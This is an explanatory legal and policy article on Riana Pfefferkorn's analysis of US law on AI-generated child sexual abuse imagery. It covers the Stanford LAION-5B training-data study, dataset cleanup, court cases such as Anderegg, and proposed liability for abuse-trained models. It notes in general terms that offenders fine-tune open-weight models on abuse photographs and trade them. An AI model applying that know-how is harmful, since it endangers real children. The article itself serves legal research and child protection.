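# Riana Pfefferkorn on open-weight image models, training data and liability for abuse imagery

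## Pfefferkorn's work and the law it starts from

Riana Pfefferkorn is a lawyer and researcher at Stanford University who studies how United States law applies to child sexual abuse material (CSAM) made with artificial intelligence. Older law rested on the assumption that someone had made such material by abusing a child in front of a camera. Generative image models, which produce new pictures from a text description or another picture, made that assumption unreliable. Pfefferkorn asks which of these new pictures the government may ban and who faces legal risk when they appear. Much of the difficulty comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter outside the developer's control.

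Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, set out the framework that her later work builds on. The legal publication Lawfare published the paper on February 5, 2024, when she was a research scholar at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a group that studied the abuse of online services. She came to the subject through internet law and civil liberties. According to *Riana Pfefferkorn*, her profile page at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), she clerked at the federal district court in Puerto Rico, practised internet litigation at the firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati and joined Stanford in 2015, working first on surveillance and cybersecurity. She became a policy fellow at HAI in the summer of 2024, and for 2026–27 she is also a non-resident fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology. Her background shows in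 the paper, where, for example, she wants Congress to fund tools that tell photographs from generated images and insists that defence lawyers, as well as the police, be able to use them.

### Why downloadable models changed the problem

The models at issue are mostly diffusion models, which learn from a large collection of images how to turn random noise, step by step, into a picture that fits a request. To stop abuse, a company that runs such a model on its own servers can refuse the request, check the picture before the user sees it, close the account and report the user. It can also use hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. In 2024 Google reported more than 600 instances of apparent CSAM that hash matching had caught among the prompts users uploaded to its generative products. The figure comes from *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*,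 a legal survey that the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) published in August 2026.

None of this happens when a person runs an open-weight model at home. Pfefferkorn notes that consumer hardware is enough. No company sees the request or the result. Developers released the first diffusion models with few safety controls. They added more in later official versions, but people kept using the early ones, and a developer cannot recall a file that others have already copied. Licence terms often forbid pornographic or illegal uses, but nobody can thoroughly enforce them.

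The other change is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples to change what it produces. It costs far less than building a model, and users can share the result as a small file that works alongside the original. By early 2024 customised models for explicit content had spread on public sites, and Pfefferkorn cites some evidence that underground trading communities had retrained models, in some cases on photographs of known victims. Lawyers must therefore consider more people. One company may release a model, someone else may alter it, a website may host the altered copy and another person may make the image, and each may know little about what the others did.

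Pfefferkorn relied on her colleagues' work for the technical side. In June 2023, Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff gave an early public account of the problem in *Generative ML and CSAM*, a joint report of the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a nonprofit that works against the sexual exploitation of children. They traced the problem to advances by open-source developers that had made generated adult content steadily more realistic, and found that people were using the same models and techniques to produce CSAM. They expected explicit images indistinguishable from photographs to become common "in the very near future". David Thiel, then the Observatory's chief technologist, next examined LAION-5B, a dataset that developers had used to train image models, and reported in December 2023 that it contained links to known abuse images. In her blog post *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, Pfefferkorn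 credited Thiel's earlier work with inspiring her own paper.

At the time, the material was still a small share of what circulated in underground communities, but Thiel and his co-authors predicted hundreds of thousands of additional reports to platforms, child-protection groups and police. The prediction has held up. US platforms must report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. According to NAAG, about 4,700 of the roughly 36.2 million reports the center received in 2023 involved generative AI; by 2025 the number was 400,000, of which the center judged more than 182,000 actionable. The reports include text requests and attempted uploads, so these figures are not counts of images. The reports also come from companies that can see what their users do, so they provide very little information about people who generate images on their own machines and never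 share them.

### Two grounds for a ban

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and this protection covers pictures, including most pornography. *Child Pornography*, a Congressional Research Service guide for Congress, lists two exceptions, obscenity and child pornography (the term federal statutes still use for CSAM). The Supreme Court gave a different reason for each exception, and nearly every argument about generated images depends on which reason applies.

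Obscenity is the older exception. Its modern test comes from *Miller v. California* (1973), and a work must meet all three parts of it:

1. The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to the prurient interest, meaning roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex.
2. The work depicts or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that the applicable state law specifically defines.
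3. The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The law bans obscenity because of its content and because it offends community standards. The test for obscenity does not depend on how the work was made or whether the people in it exist.

The exception for child pornography dates from *New York v. Ferber* (1982). Ferber had sold an undercover police officer two films of young boys, and New York's highest court threw out the conviction because the state's law also covered material that was not obscene. The Supreme Court reinstated the law. A federal appeals court recounted the Supreme Court's reasons in the opinion that Law.co published as *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). Such films are a permanent record of the abuse, each further viewer adds to the harm, and selling them gives people a financial motive to abuse more children. The Court weighed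 these harms against the films' expressive value, which it thought slight at best. The *Miller* test for obscenity was inadequate because its questions have no bearing on whether anyone hurt a child.

Most sexually explicit images of children fall under both exceptions, but some material falls under only one. Obscene films of adults fall only under the obscenity exception. Pfefferkorn also gives the example of a journalist's photograph of a soldier sexually abusing a child in a war zone. The picture has serious political value, so it is not obscene under the *Miller* test, but it shows the abuse of a real child. Drawings can be obscene even when no child was involved. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction over three anime images because the jury could reasonably find them obscene. Pfefferkorn also points to a 2022 decision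 in which another appeals court reversed a jury conviction over a simple drawing of an adolescent girl, which the judges did not find patently offensive.

The two exceptions also differ in how they treat private possession at home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a person for keeping obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) it refused to extend that protection to photographs of real children, reasoning that a ban on possession would shrink the market and encourage owners to destroy the pictures. A prosecutor who can prove that a real child was harmed therefore has a stronger case against a private collector than one who can prove only obscenity.

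### What the Supreme Court struck down in 2002

Congress first tried to cover computer-made images in 1996, when it extended the definition of child pornography to any sexually explicit picture that "appears to be" of a minor, even if no minor had taken part. A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry challenged the law, and in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Supreme Court struck that language down as overbroad because it also banned a substantial amount of lawful speech. Read literally, the ban covered a Renaissance painting of a mythological scene, or a film in which adults played teenagers. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that virtual material "records no crime and creates no victims by its production".

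The government had also argued that offenders might use virtual images to seduce children, or might be stirred by them to commit abuse. Kennedy answered that the state may not keep speech from adults just because children might get hold of it, and that a tendency to encourage crime is too remote a ground for a ban. The government also argued that virtual images sustained the market for real ones. The Court thought the opposite more likely, because few pornographers would risk prison by abusing children if computer-generated images were interchangeable with real ones.

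The government's last argument was that, as imaging improved, prosecutors would struggle to prove that any given picture showed a real child. The majority replied that the state may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but wrote that the government might have a compelling interest in some regulation if technology ever did defeat prosecutions. Pfefferkorn sides with the majority. She observes that defendants have claimed for decades that their pictures might be computer-made, and that the claim has almost always failed because courts expect some evidence about the particular images, not just proof that the technology exists. She predicts that this pattern will hold, but she wrote before photorealistic generators were common in criminal cases, so her prediction is less secure than her account of the past.

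The Court did not rule on the 1996 definition's clause covering morphed images, because nobody had challenged it. These are images altered or generated so that an identifiable real child appears in a sexual scene. Kennedy remarked that they "implicate the interests of real children" and are closer to the films in *Ferber*.

### The PROTECT Act of 2003

Congress responded within about a year with the PROTECT Act, which replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from". It defined the new phrase to mean that an ordinary person viewing the image would conclude that it showed an actual minor, and excluded drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. The definition's wording, "virtually indistinguishable", had appeared the year before in Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's separate opinion in *Free Speech Coalition*. Judge Graeff explained in *Douglas A. Brasse v. State of Maryland* in 2025 that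 O'Connor had proposed reading the 1996 law that way to save its ban on virtual images. But she was dissenting on that point, and the majority had seen her reading and struck the language down anyway. That suggests a statute adopting her reading might not survive either.

Pfefferkorn finds it hard to see a meaningful difference between the old phrase and the new one. Several legal scholars and some of the legislators had already reached the same view. Senators Leahy, Biden and Feingold warned at the time that the new definitions "risk crossing the constitutional line".

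Title 18, the federal criminal code, defines child pornography in Section 2256(8). The definition covers images whose production involved a real minor, computer images "indistinguishable from" those of a real minor, and images altered to show an identifiable minor. Section 2252A makes it a crime to knowingly possess, receive or distribute such material, with narrower rules for morphed images. Section 1466A, a child obscenity statute added by the PROTECT Act, makes it a crime to produce, distribute, receive or possess obscene images of minors, even if the minor depicted does not exist.

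Pfefferkorn calls the combination a "belt and suspenders" approach. If the courts struck down the new definition as they had the old one, section 1466A would still stand because it rests on *Miller*. For twenty years, prosecutors rarely used section 1466A. Pfefferkorn's database search in December 2023 returned 7,475 cases citing section 2252A and 138 citing section 1466A. She suggests, without claiming to know, that prosecutors preferred charges that were easier to prove. Someone who knowingly holds a photograph of abuse has almost no defence, while an obscenity charge requires a jury to apply all three parts of *Miller*.

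### The 2003 wording in court

When Pfefferkorn wrote, no court had decided whether the "indistinguishable from" clause is constitutional. One defendant tried to raise the question in 2005, but the government had charged him under a different statute. In 2009 a federal judge in Alabama called the clause "forward-looking", meaning it would apply if the technology ever arrived. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court considered another part of the PROTECT Act and repeated that the child-protection rationale does not extend to material made without children.

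No court appears to have ruled on the federal clause since, although an unreported trial-court order may exist. The nearest decision is the Maryland case, in which the Appellate Court of Maryland in March 2025 upheld the state's ban on computer-generated images "indistinguishable from an actual and identifiable child". The defendant had possessed video of a real child, so he could win only by showing that the law was too broad in general. Graeff rejected that argument by reading the statute to apply only where the image depicts a real child whose identity someone could establish, which makes it a law about morphed images. The federal clause does not contain the word "identifiable", and reading the word into it would make the clause largely redundant, because the next clause of section 2256(8) already covers identifiable minors.

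The most important federal ruling on AI-generated CSAM so far did not address the "indistinguishable from" clause, because the possession charge at issue required obscenity. Prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, under section 1466A, alleging that he had used the open-weight model Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make obscene images of children who do not exist, and had sent some to a minor. On August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, relied on *Stanley* and *Free Speech Coalition* to hold that the government could not punish him for possessing the images at home. The charges of producing and distributing them remain. In the opinion on Law.co, the judges expressed "misgivings" about applying a 2002 precedent to current technology, and two of the three asked the Supreme Court for guidance.

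Other recent cases follow the same pattern. The Justice Department's February 2026 press release, *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses*, describes an Ohio man whom a jury convicted over both recordings of real children and AI-generated images, with the generated images treated as obscene. Pfefferkorn had anticipated this choice of charge. If an image depicts no identifiable child and comes from a model not trained on photographs of abuse, a prosecutor who charges it as child pornography risks a court striking down the 2003 definition altogether, while an obscenity charge puts only that case at risk. The recent charges are consistent with this reasoning, though prosecutors have not said that it guided them. As long as they keep to section 1466A, the courts may have no reason to decide the older question.

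## What the Stanford study found in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is an index of almost six billion images on the public web, each paired with a short description. LAION, a nonprofit, assembled it in 2022. The German schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann founded LAION in 2021 to create open datasets. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), a study of another LAION product, LAION took the data from Common Crawl, a US nonprofit that has copied public websites since 2008. LAION extracted each image's link and its alternative text, which describes the image for people who cannot see it. Software then discarded pairs whose text and image did not seem to match.

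LAION-5B contains links to images, not the images themselves. Each entry also includes a caption, the image's dimensions and a few automated guesses, such as whether the image is sexually explicit. To train a model, developers run a program that follows the links and downloads the images, so they end up with copies of files that LAION only linked to.

Stability AI funded the development of LAION-5B, and developers trained the Stable Diffusion series of open-weight models on parts of it. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed David Thiel nine days after the Stanford study came out. Thiel said the first Stable Diffusion models had learned from a broad cross-section of the dataset, including entries that its own labels marked as probably explicit. People had since built altered models, thousands by Thiel's guess, on one early version, Stable Diffusion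 1.5.

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) reports that in 2021 Richard Vencu, a LAION engineer, told a researcher that they had tried to remove illegal material but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 someone flagged a suspicious entry on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. Seven months later, an engineer replied that the link was dead and that they had removed the entry anyway. The AI researcher Alex Champandard later took similar concerns to Thiel. The sample that prompted the study produced no matches with known abuse images, but Thiel's group decided to work out how to search the dataset properly, and started in September 2023.

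### How the search worked

Before the Stanford study, the evidence was anecdotal, partly because US law does not let ordinary researchers look for abuse images, even to count them. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) combined several automated methods so that nobody at Stanford had to view the material.

The first was PhotoDNA, a Microsoft hash-matching service. It uses perceptual hashes, fingerprints that stay much the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Thiel's group submitted links from the dataset, and Microsoft's system fetched each picture and checked it for a match. The group then passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose analysts may lawfully examine such images. The analysts threw out false matches and set aside pictures in which they could not judge the person's age.

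The group then used the confirmed matches as starting points for a similarity analysis to find other entries with related content. The outside check came early because an unrelated image among the starting points would have misdirected the search. The analysis produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates, which the group also ran through PhotoDNA.

Hash matching can find only pictures that someone has already catalogued. To look for others, the group used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, that estimates how likely an unfamiliar picture is to show abuse. The group sent the highest-scoring results to the Canadian analysts. Finally, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children supplied cryptographic hashes of known images, which the group could compare with hashes already stored in the dataset's metadata. These hashes match only exact copies, so changing a single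 pixel prevents a match.

### The count and its limits

The study found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. The suspected instances make up only about one in 1.8 million of the dataset's entries, but Thiel wrote that anyone who had downloaded the images for the whole dataset as late as the end of 2023 would have "thousands of illegal images". That conclusion relies on the suspected cases as well as the validated ones.

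Thiel called the count a significant undercount. Lists of known abuse images are incomplete, the classifiers make mistakes, and he had no copy of the pictures as they were when LAION indexed them. About 30% of the links he checked were already dead. If those had led to abuse images at the same rate as the live links, the true total would be about 43% higher than his count, within the 30 to 50% range he gave Hendrix. He expected the rate among dead links to be higher because hosts take such material down.

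In the same interview he said his "gut feeling" was that the total was two to five times what he had found. The study did not measure that total, and he noted how much of the material was ambiguous. He did not say whether he was multiplying the suspected cases or the validated ones. The total would be roughly 2,000 to 5,000 images if he meant the validated cases, or 6,500 to 16,000 if he meant the suspected ones.

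### Withdrawal and re-release

LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023, the day before Stanford published. LAION (2023) said that its datasets "offer only links to content on the public web, with no images", and that it had filtered out illegal content before release. It also took down an older dataset, LAION-400M. Google told 404 Media that it had used LAION-400M to train the first research version of its Imagen model, which it never released, and that no version of Imagen had used LAION-5B.

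Thiel gave LAION some credit for trying. But its filter relied on software that estimated what a picture showed and compared the result with a list of unwanted terms, some of them legal concepts that such software is poorly suited to recognise. He told Hendrix that LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image while assembling the dataset if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. LAION later largely agreed. *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024), its August 2024 account of the cleaned dataset, concluded that the best current filters are not reliable enough on their own and urged other developers to obtain hash lists from expert organisations. LAION also complained that Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months, and that its own response was delayed because it learned of the study from Bloomberg only one day before publication.

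If LAION had deleted only the few thousand offending links from the dataset, it would have exposed them. Many people had copies of the original, and the sites that hosted it kept a public history of changes, so anyone could have compared the two versions and listed the addresses of abuse images, some of them still working. Thiel began the project hoping to find the links and have them removed, but gave up on that plan for this reason. He told 404 Media that sites should stop hosting the datasets altogether.

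LAION's solution was to remove far more than it needed to. Re-LAION-5B omits about 65 million entries in one version and 176 million in a stricter one. Even in the smaller removal, only about one in 29,000 of the missing entries is a suspect link. People who hold old copies can delete everything missing from the new release without learning which entries were suspect. Some have since done this. The team that built the image dataset in *MONET* (2026) kept only those LAION entries that also appear in the stricter version, which removed 1.29 million images, and then applied further filters.

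LAION found the links by comparing its records with more than 16 million hashes from the Canadian Centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with a list from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported as validated. LAION called 2,236 a "strict upper bound", argued that most of the links probably no longer worked, and said the result refuted claims of many thousands.

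The recount sets an upper limit only on material that the partner organisations knew of by July 2024 and that exact fingerprints could catch. It would miss a resized copy of a known image or an image that no one had yet reported. Thiel's higher guess covered the whole dataset, including uncatalogued images, so the recount neither supports it nor rules it out.

### What the images did to the models

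In a statement to 404 Media responding to the study, Stability AI said that it had trained its models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B and then fine-tuned them to reduce remaining problems, and that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5. Stability AI did not explain in the statement what the training filter had removed, and a filtered subset can still contain abuse images. Thiel counted entries in the whole dataset, so his figures do not show how many were in the part used to train any particular model. In LAION's recount, 788 of the 1,714 entries that matched Thiel's list were in the English-language portion, which gives some idea of how the material was spread.

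It is harder to determine what difference the images made. Image models can combine things they learned separately. A model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut riding a horse, even if it never trained on such a picture. Before the study, people who worked on the problem generally assumed that models produced CSAM the same way, by combining what they learned from adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children. The Stanford Internet Observatory's public summary, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, presented the new finding as evidence that models had trained directly on abuse images.

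Thiel wrote in the report that the amount of CSAM did not necessarily mean it had drastically changed what the models could produce, beyond their ability to combine the two concepts, but that "it likely does still exert influence". He was more worried about repetition. Some images appeared in the dataset many times, and a model trained repeatedly on the same picture is more likely to reproduce the likeness of the person in it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of a later dataset, gives this concern some independent support by citing research in which Stable Diffusion generated near-copies of pictures from its training data. However, that research was not about abuse images, and it does not show that a model has reproduced any victim's picture this way.

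The study established that abuse images were in the dataset and made a plausible case that they affected the models, but it did not measure the effect. A direct test would compare two models whose training differed only in those images, and researchers would have to test how readily each one produced illegal output. Thiel told Hendrix that the effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5 still needed study.

Removing the abuse images would therefore not have removed the capability. Thiel attributed it to the combination of abuse images, ordinary pictures of children and adult sexual content, and the last two would have remained. He suggested that developers exclude more from future training data, such as explicit material or images of children.

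Ana-Maria Cretu and her collaborators have since tested the second option. Koltermann (2026) explains in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* that they evaluated more than twenty automated ways of finding children in training images, and none was accurate enough to clear a large dataset. They then trained models with and without such filtering and tested them on a harmless substitute for the illegal content. Filtering made pictures of children somewhat harder to produce, but not hard enough to stop a determined user. It also had side effects, because models learn much else from photographs of children. These experiments removed far more than the few thousand images at issue in LAION-5B, so it is very unlikely that removing only those images would have protected anyone from misuse of the finished model.

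There are still good reasons to remove them. Dan Sexton of the Internet Watch Foundation told 404 Media that getting the pictures taken down anywhere, including from datasets, matters to a victim. Every developer who follows the links makes another copy. When LAION released the cleaned version, Thiel praised its improvements but wanted the "tainted models" withdrawn next (ABC News, *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*).

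### Later finds in other datasets

Stanford had scanned only LAION's data, so the study could not show how common the problem was. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported a second case, in NudeNet. That dataset contains more than 700,000 images, which researchers use to build tools for detecting nudity, and it had been available for download since June 2019. The Centre found nearly 680 images, about one in a thousand, that it knew or suspected to show the sexual abuse or exploitation of minors, or other harmful treatment of them. More than 120 showed known victims. The proportion was far higher than in LAION-5B, although the Centre counted a broader category than Stanford had. The Centre did not look for abuse images that were new to it. More than 250 academic works had cited NudeNet, used it or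 used a classifier trained on it, so some of the tools meant to keep explicit pictures off the internet had been trained on images of abuse.

The largest reported find came from Amazon, which filed hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected CSAM with the National Center in 2025, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. Amazon had scanned data it gathered to train its models, and said it removed the material before training. The number of reports is not a reliable measure of the number of images, because Amazon deliberately set its matching threshold low and acknowledged "a high percentage of false positives". It also gave the National Center almost no information about where the pictures came from, so investigators had nothing to follow up. Google and OpenAI said they too had found and reported potential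 CSAM in training data, while Anthropic said it had not reported any from its own. The National Center described the other companies' reports as few but useful.

Amazon's reports also distorted the public statistics. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, posted in January 2026, explains how. The National Center's reporting form has a single checkbox for generative AI, and companies tick it both for generated images and for photographs found in training data. In the first half of 2025 the center received 485,000 reports with the box ticked, which newspapers and a Senate press release cited as evidence of a surge in generated images. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them, so at least 78% did not concern generated images. Pfefferkorn asked the center to redesign the form. For the full year, Bloomberg's total of more than a million AI-related reports is far above the 400,000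 in the attorneys general's survey, possibly because the lower figure leaves out Amazon's reports.

Other collections probably contain such links too. DataComp CommonPool, which its creators intended as a successor to LAION-5B, draws on the same web crawl and overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, although overlap alone does not show that abuse images are present. Outsiders cannot check the training data of many commercial models at all, because developers have grown wary of disclosing it. Thiel told Hendrix that he had been able to examine LAION-5B only because it was open, and that he suspected closed models had the same problem to varying degrees.

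In July 2026 the law firm Lieff Cabraser added Stability AI to a class action against Elon Musk's company xAI, alleging that Stability AI had trained its open-weight models on CSAM. In August a survivor of childhood abuse brought a separate suit, described in the Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images*, alleging that xAI had trained its chatbot on pictures of her abuse. Unlike LAION's critics, the survivor has no public dataset to search for the pictures.

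## When training data makes an image or a model unlawful

Less than seven weeks after the Stanford study, Pfefferkorn argued that an image produced by a model can be unlawful because the model's training data included abuse images, even if the image it produces shows no real child.

### Sorting generated images

Pfefferkorn first applies section 2252A, the federal child pornography statute, to sexually explicit images of children made with generative models. As written, it appears to cover three kinds:

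- **Abuse-trained images** come from a model whose training data included photographic CSAM. They fall under the clause on images that involve "the use of a minor", and they need not look realistic.
- **Morphed images** show an identifiable real child. The statute covers distributing them and producing them with intent to distribute, but not merely possessing them.
- **Photorealistic images** are those an ordinary viewer would take for photographs of a real child. The "indistinguishable from" clause of 2003 covers them whatever the model's training data.

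An image can belong to more than one of these categories. Pfefferkorn calls an image wholly virtual if it is not morphed and the model that made it was not trained on abuse imagery. Such an image may still be photorealistic.

The Constitution limits what Congress may ban, so she then asks which of these categories involve harm to a real child. She expects courts to protect photorealistic images that are wholly virtual, unless they are obscene, because realism alone harms nobody. Most federal appeals courts that have considered morphed images have ruled that the First Amendment does not protect them, because they damage the child's reputation, privacy and emotional wellbeing. The Eighth Circuit disagreed in 2014 and considered morphed images protected speech if they were made without any photograph of abuse. It still rejected the defendant's challenge to a distribution charge, because the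 government had a compelling interest in protecting the child from that harm.

Pfefferkorn reduces the analysis to a chart with three questions, taken in order:

1. Is the image obscene? If so, the government can ban it under section 1466A, the child obscenity statute.
2. If not, does it depict an identifiable minor? If so, the government can ban it under section 2252A.
3. If not, did the model train on any photographic CSAM? If so, the government can "likely" ban the image under section 2252A. Otherwise it cannot.

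The word "likely" appears only in the answer about training data. It marks the least settled part of her scheme.

### Three cases

Suppose a man uses a downloaded model at home to make an obscene image of a child who does not exist, and shows it to nobody. The chart stops at its first question because the image is obscene, but the chart does not cover private possession, which Pfefferkorn discusses later in the paper. She thought obscene, wholly virtual images made at home posed the closest constitutional question. In 2026, the Seventh Circuit decided the possession issue for the defendant in *Anderegg*.

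Training data could change the result in this case. Pfefferkorn thinks the government can "surely" ban private possession of images generated by a model trained on photographic CSAM, as it can ban possession of the photographs themselves. A prosecutor who could prove that the model had trained on such material might avoid the *Anderegg* ruling by charging the man under section 2252A. The advocacy group PACT, in its response to the decision, *Federal appeals court holds that home possession of AI-generated CSAM is constitutionally protected*, objected that generated images are "not created in a vacuum" because the technology depends on the images it has learned from. That is true of every generated image, but Pfefferkorn's argument applies only where the training data included photographs of abuse.

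If someone makes an image of a recognisable child and sends it to others, Section 2252A covers the image because of whom it depicts, even if a jury does not find it obscene. The training data is then irrelevant. If the maker had kept the image private, the section would not have applied unless the image was photorealistic or came from a model trained on abuse imagery. Pfefferkorn adds that the argument from harm is weaker when the child does not know the image exists.

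Suppose two people use different models, only one of which was trained on photographic CSAM, and produce identical images that are not obscene and depict no identifiable child. On Pfefferkorn's analysis, the image from the model trained on CSAM is probably unlawful and the other is protected speech. Such cases should be rare, because most sexually explicit images of children are obscene. After *Anderegg*, whether a model was trained on CSAM may matter more often in cases of private possession.

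### The argument about abuse-trained images

In *Ferber*, the Supreme Court reasoned that the continued circulation of abuse images harms the children in them again. Pfefferkorn extends that reasoning to the use of those images for training. She argues that generating new images is "predicated on" training sets that contain these children, so producing an image with a model trained on abuse imagery arguably does create victims. The Court had said in *Free Speech Coalition* that the production of virtual images creates none.

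Pfefferkorn also argues that if people trade abuse photographs to train models, the trade may give others a financial reason to produce more. She cites no evidence that such a market existed. She concludes that, on either argument, an image from a model trained on abuse photographs has "a proximate link to the crime from which it came". The phrase comes from *Free Speech Coalition*, where the Court used it to explain its decision in *Ferber*.

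*Free Speech Coalition* leaves room for this argument because the Court was considering images made without real children. Even so, a court that accepted it would be going further than *Ferber*, where the films recorded the abuse and everyone who watched them saw the victims. When a model trained on abuse imagery produces an image of no identifiable child, the viewer does not see any of the children whose photographs went into the model. The harm of reusing those photographs happened earlier, when somebody collected them and trained the model. That harm is a strong reason to punish that person, but a weaker reason to punish someone who later possesses an image the model produced.

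The demand argument would connect the later user to the harm more directly, if the market exists. The British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, published in May 2026, reports that offenders train models on "vast quantities of abuse imagery" and sell them to other offenders at significant profit. This shows demand for the models, but it does not show that anyone has abused a child to supply training data, and offenders already have large collections of old photographs to use. Without better evidence, the argument is close to one the Court rejected in 2002, that virtual images might indirectly lead to abuse.

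### A few images among billions

The argument is also harder to apply when abuse images make up a tiny part of the training data. Under Pfefferkorn's chart, "any" photographic CSAM is enough, but the suspected entries in LAION-5B were about one in 1.8 million. If someone fine-tunes a model on a folder of abuse photographs, those photographs plainly shape what it produces. Their effect on a general-purpose model's output is much less certain, and Thiel's study did not measure it. A defendant could argue that the model would have produced much the same image without the abuse photographs.

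One answer is that reusing the photographs harmed the children, however little it changed the model. But that argument applies equally to every picture the model makes, including a picture of a mountain.

Pfefferkorn asks what the law should do about adult pornography, or images that are not sexual at all, from models trained on LAION-5B. Such images may have photographic CSAM "somewhere in their metaphorical DNA", but they have no visible connection to the abuse of children. She sees significant constitutional problems with prosecuting anyone over them. She thinks the practical question of what to do about them is more pressing than the legal one, but does not answer either.

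A court could limit the rule to images that depict child sexual abuse. It would then have to explain why the depiction and the abuse photographs in the training data together justify a ban when neither does so alone. The best explanation is that the photographs helped the model depict abuse. Pfefferkorn's argument is therefore much stronger for a model fine-tuned on such photographs than for a general-purpose model with a few of them in its training data.

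### Proving what a model learned from

Even if a court accepts the argument, prosecutors will need proof. Since 2002, courts have repeatedly held that the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that an alleged abuse photograph shows a real child. Prosecutors can often do this with the picture alone, and courts have not required expert witnesses. But prosecutors normally can't tell from a generated image what its model was trained on. They would have to work out which model made it, including any fine-tuning, and then prove what was in the training data.

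It may be impossible to prove what a model was trained on when someone has simply downloaded the image from the internet. That person may not know which model produced it, and many developers do not disclose their training data. An image showing a known victim's face would be strong evidence, because either the model was trained on photographs of that victim or someone morphed the face into the picture. Pfefferkorn suggests that a witness might also testify about the training data if anyone can find out what it contained.

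Pfefferkorn expects that proving an accused producer trained a model on abuse photographs would be more feasible. She suggests that prosecutors might concentrate on people who make or distribute images from such models, especially on a large scale. She thinks these cases should take priority over obscenity cases about wholly virtual images, even if they cost more to prosecute. This approach would also focus the law on the people to whom her argument best applies.

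### The gap for models

Pfefferkorn also noted that, as of early 2024, federal CSAM law did not seem to cover models trained on photographs of abuse. The files that result from fine-tuning contain numerical values learned from pictures, not the pictures themselves. A person could therefore apparently possess or share such a model without violating federal CSAM law, even though possessing the photographs is a serious crime.

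A prosecutor might dispute this, because federal law counts stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image" as a visual depiction, and image models have sometimes reproduced near-copies of their training pictures. But Pfefferkorn's reading seems more natural. A model can produce an enormous range of images, most of them lawful, and treating it as a stored copy of one of them would greatly stretch the definition.

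Pfefferkorn explains that CSAM law had never dealt with tools because people have traditionally made CSAM with general-purpose equipment. The law punishes using a digital camera or Photoshop for that purpose, not owning one. In other areas, Congress has banned tools whose "primary or sole functionality is illegal". She cites section 2512 of Title 18, on devices for eavesdropping on communications, and section 1201 of Title 17, on tools for bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted works. Such laws let Congress act against specialised devices without criminalising ordinary technology.

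Pfefferkorn suggests that Congress add "a narrowly drawn provision" on the knowing and intentional misuse of machine-learning tools to make CSAM. The passage's heading refers to trafficking in "abuse-trained" tools. She expects a constitutional challenge to such a law, but thinks the law might survive because an abuse-trained tool, like an abuse-trained image, has a proximate link to crimes against real children.

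Pfefferkorn does not draft the offence, and the existing statutes do not settle whether it should cover every abuse-trained model or only those whose primary function is illegal. Those statutes depend on what a device is for, while "abuse-trained" describes how someone made the model. A general-purpose model can be abuse-trained and still have almost entirely lawful uses. Requiring an illegal primary function as well would exclude that model but still cover the specialised ones. Without that requirement, the offence could apply to software that many people use for ordinary work. Her reasons for exempting cameras and Photoshop favour the requirement.

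Pfefferkorn clearly prefers a narrow law to a broad ban, but she does not firmly recommend that Congress create this offence. In the introduction, she writes that Congress has an opportunity to reduce the harm by, among other things, "carefully crafting new legislation" aimed narrowly at models trained on photographic abuse imagery. At the end of her policy discussion, however, she says she raises her options "not to endorse or reject them" but to show how careful the response will have to be.

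### What a person would have to know

Pfefferkorn argues that any such offence must require knowledge, and uses LAION-5B to show why. Many people had downloaded or shared the dataset before anyone told them it linked to abuse images. She writes that "surely" not all of them are culpable under current CSAM law, particularly since they held only links. People who followed the links and downloaded the images, however, may have had actual CSAM on their computers. Those who only downloaded a finished model had neither the links nor the images. None of these people necessarily knew that abuse images were involved.

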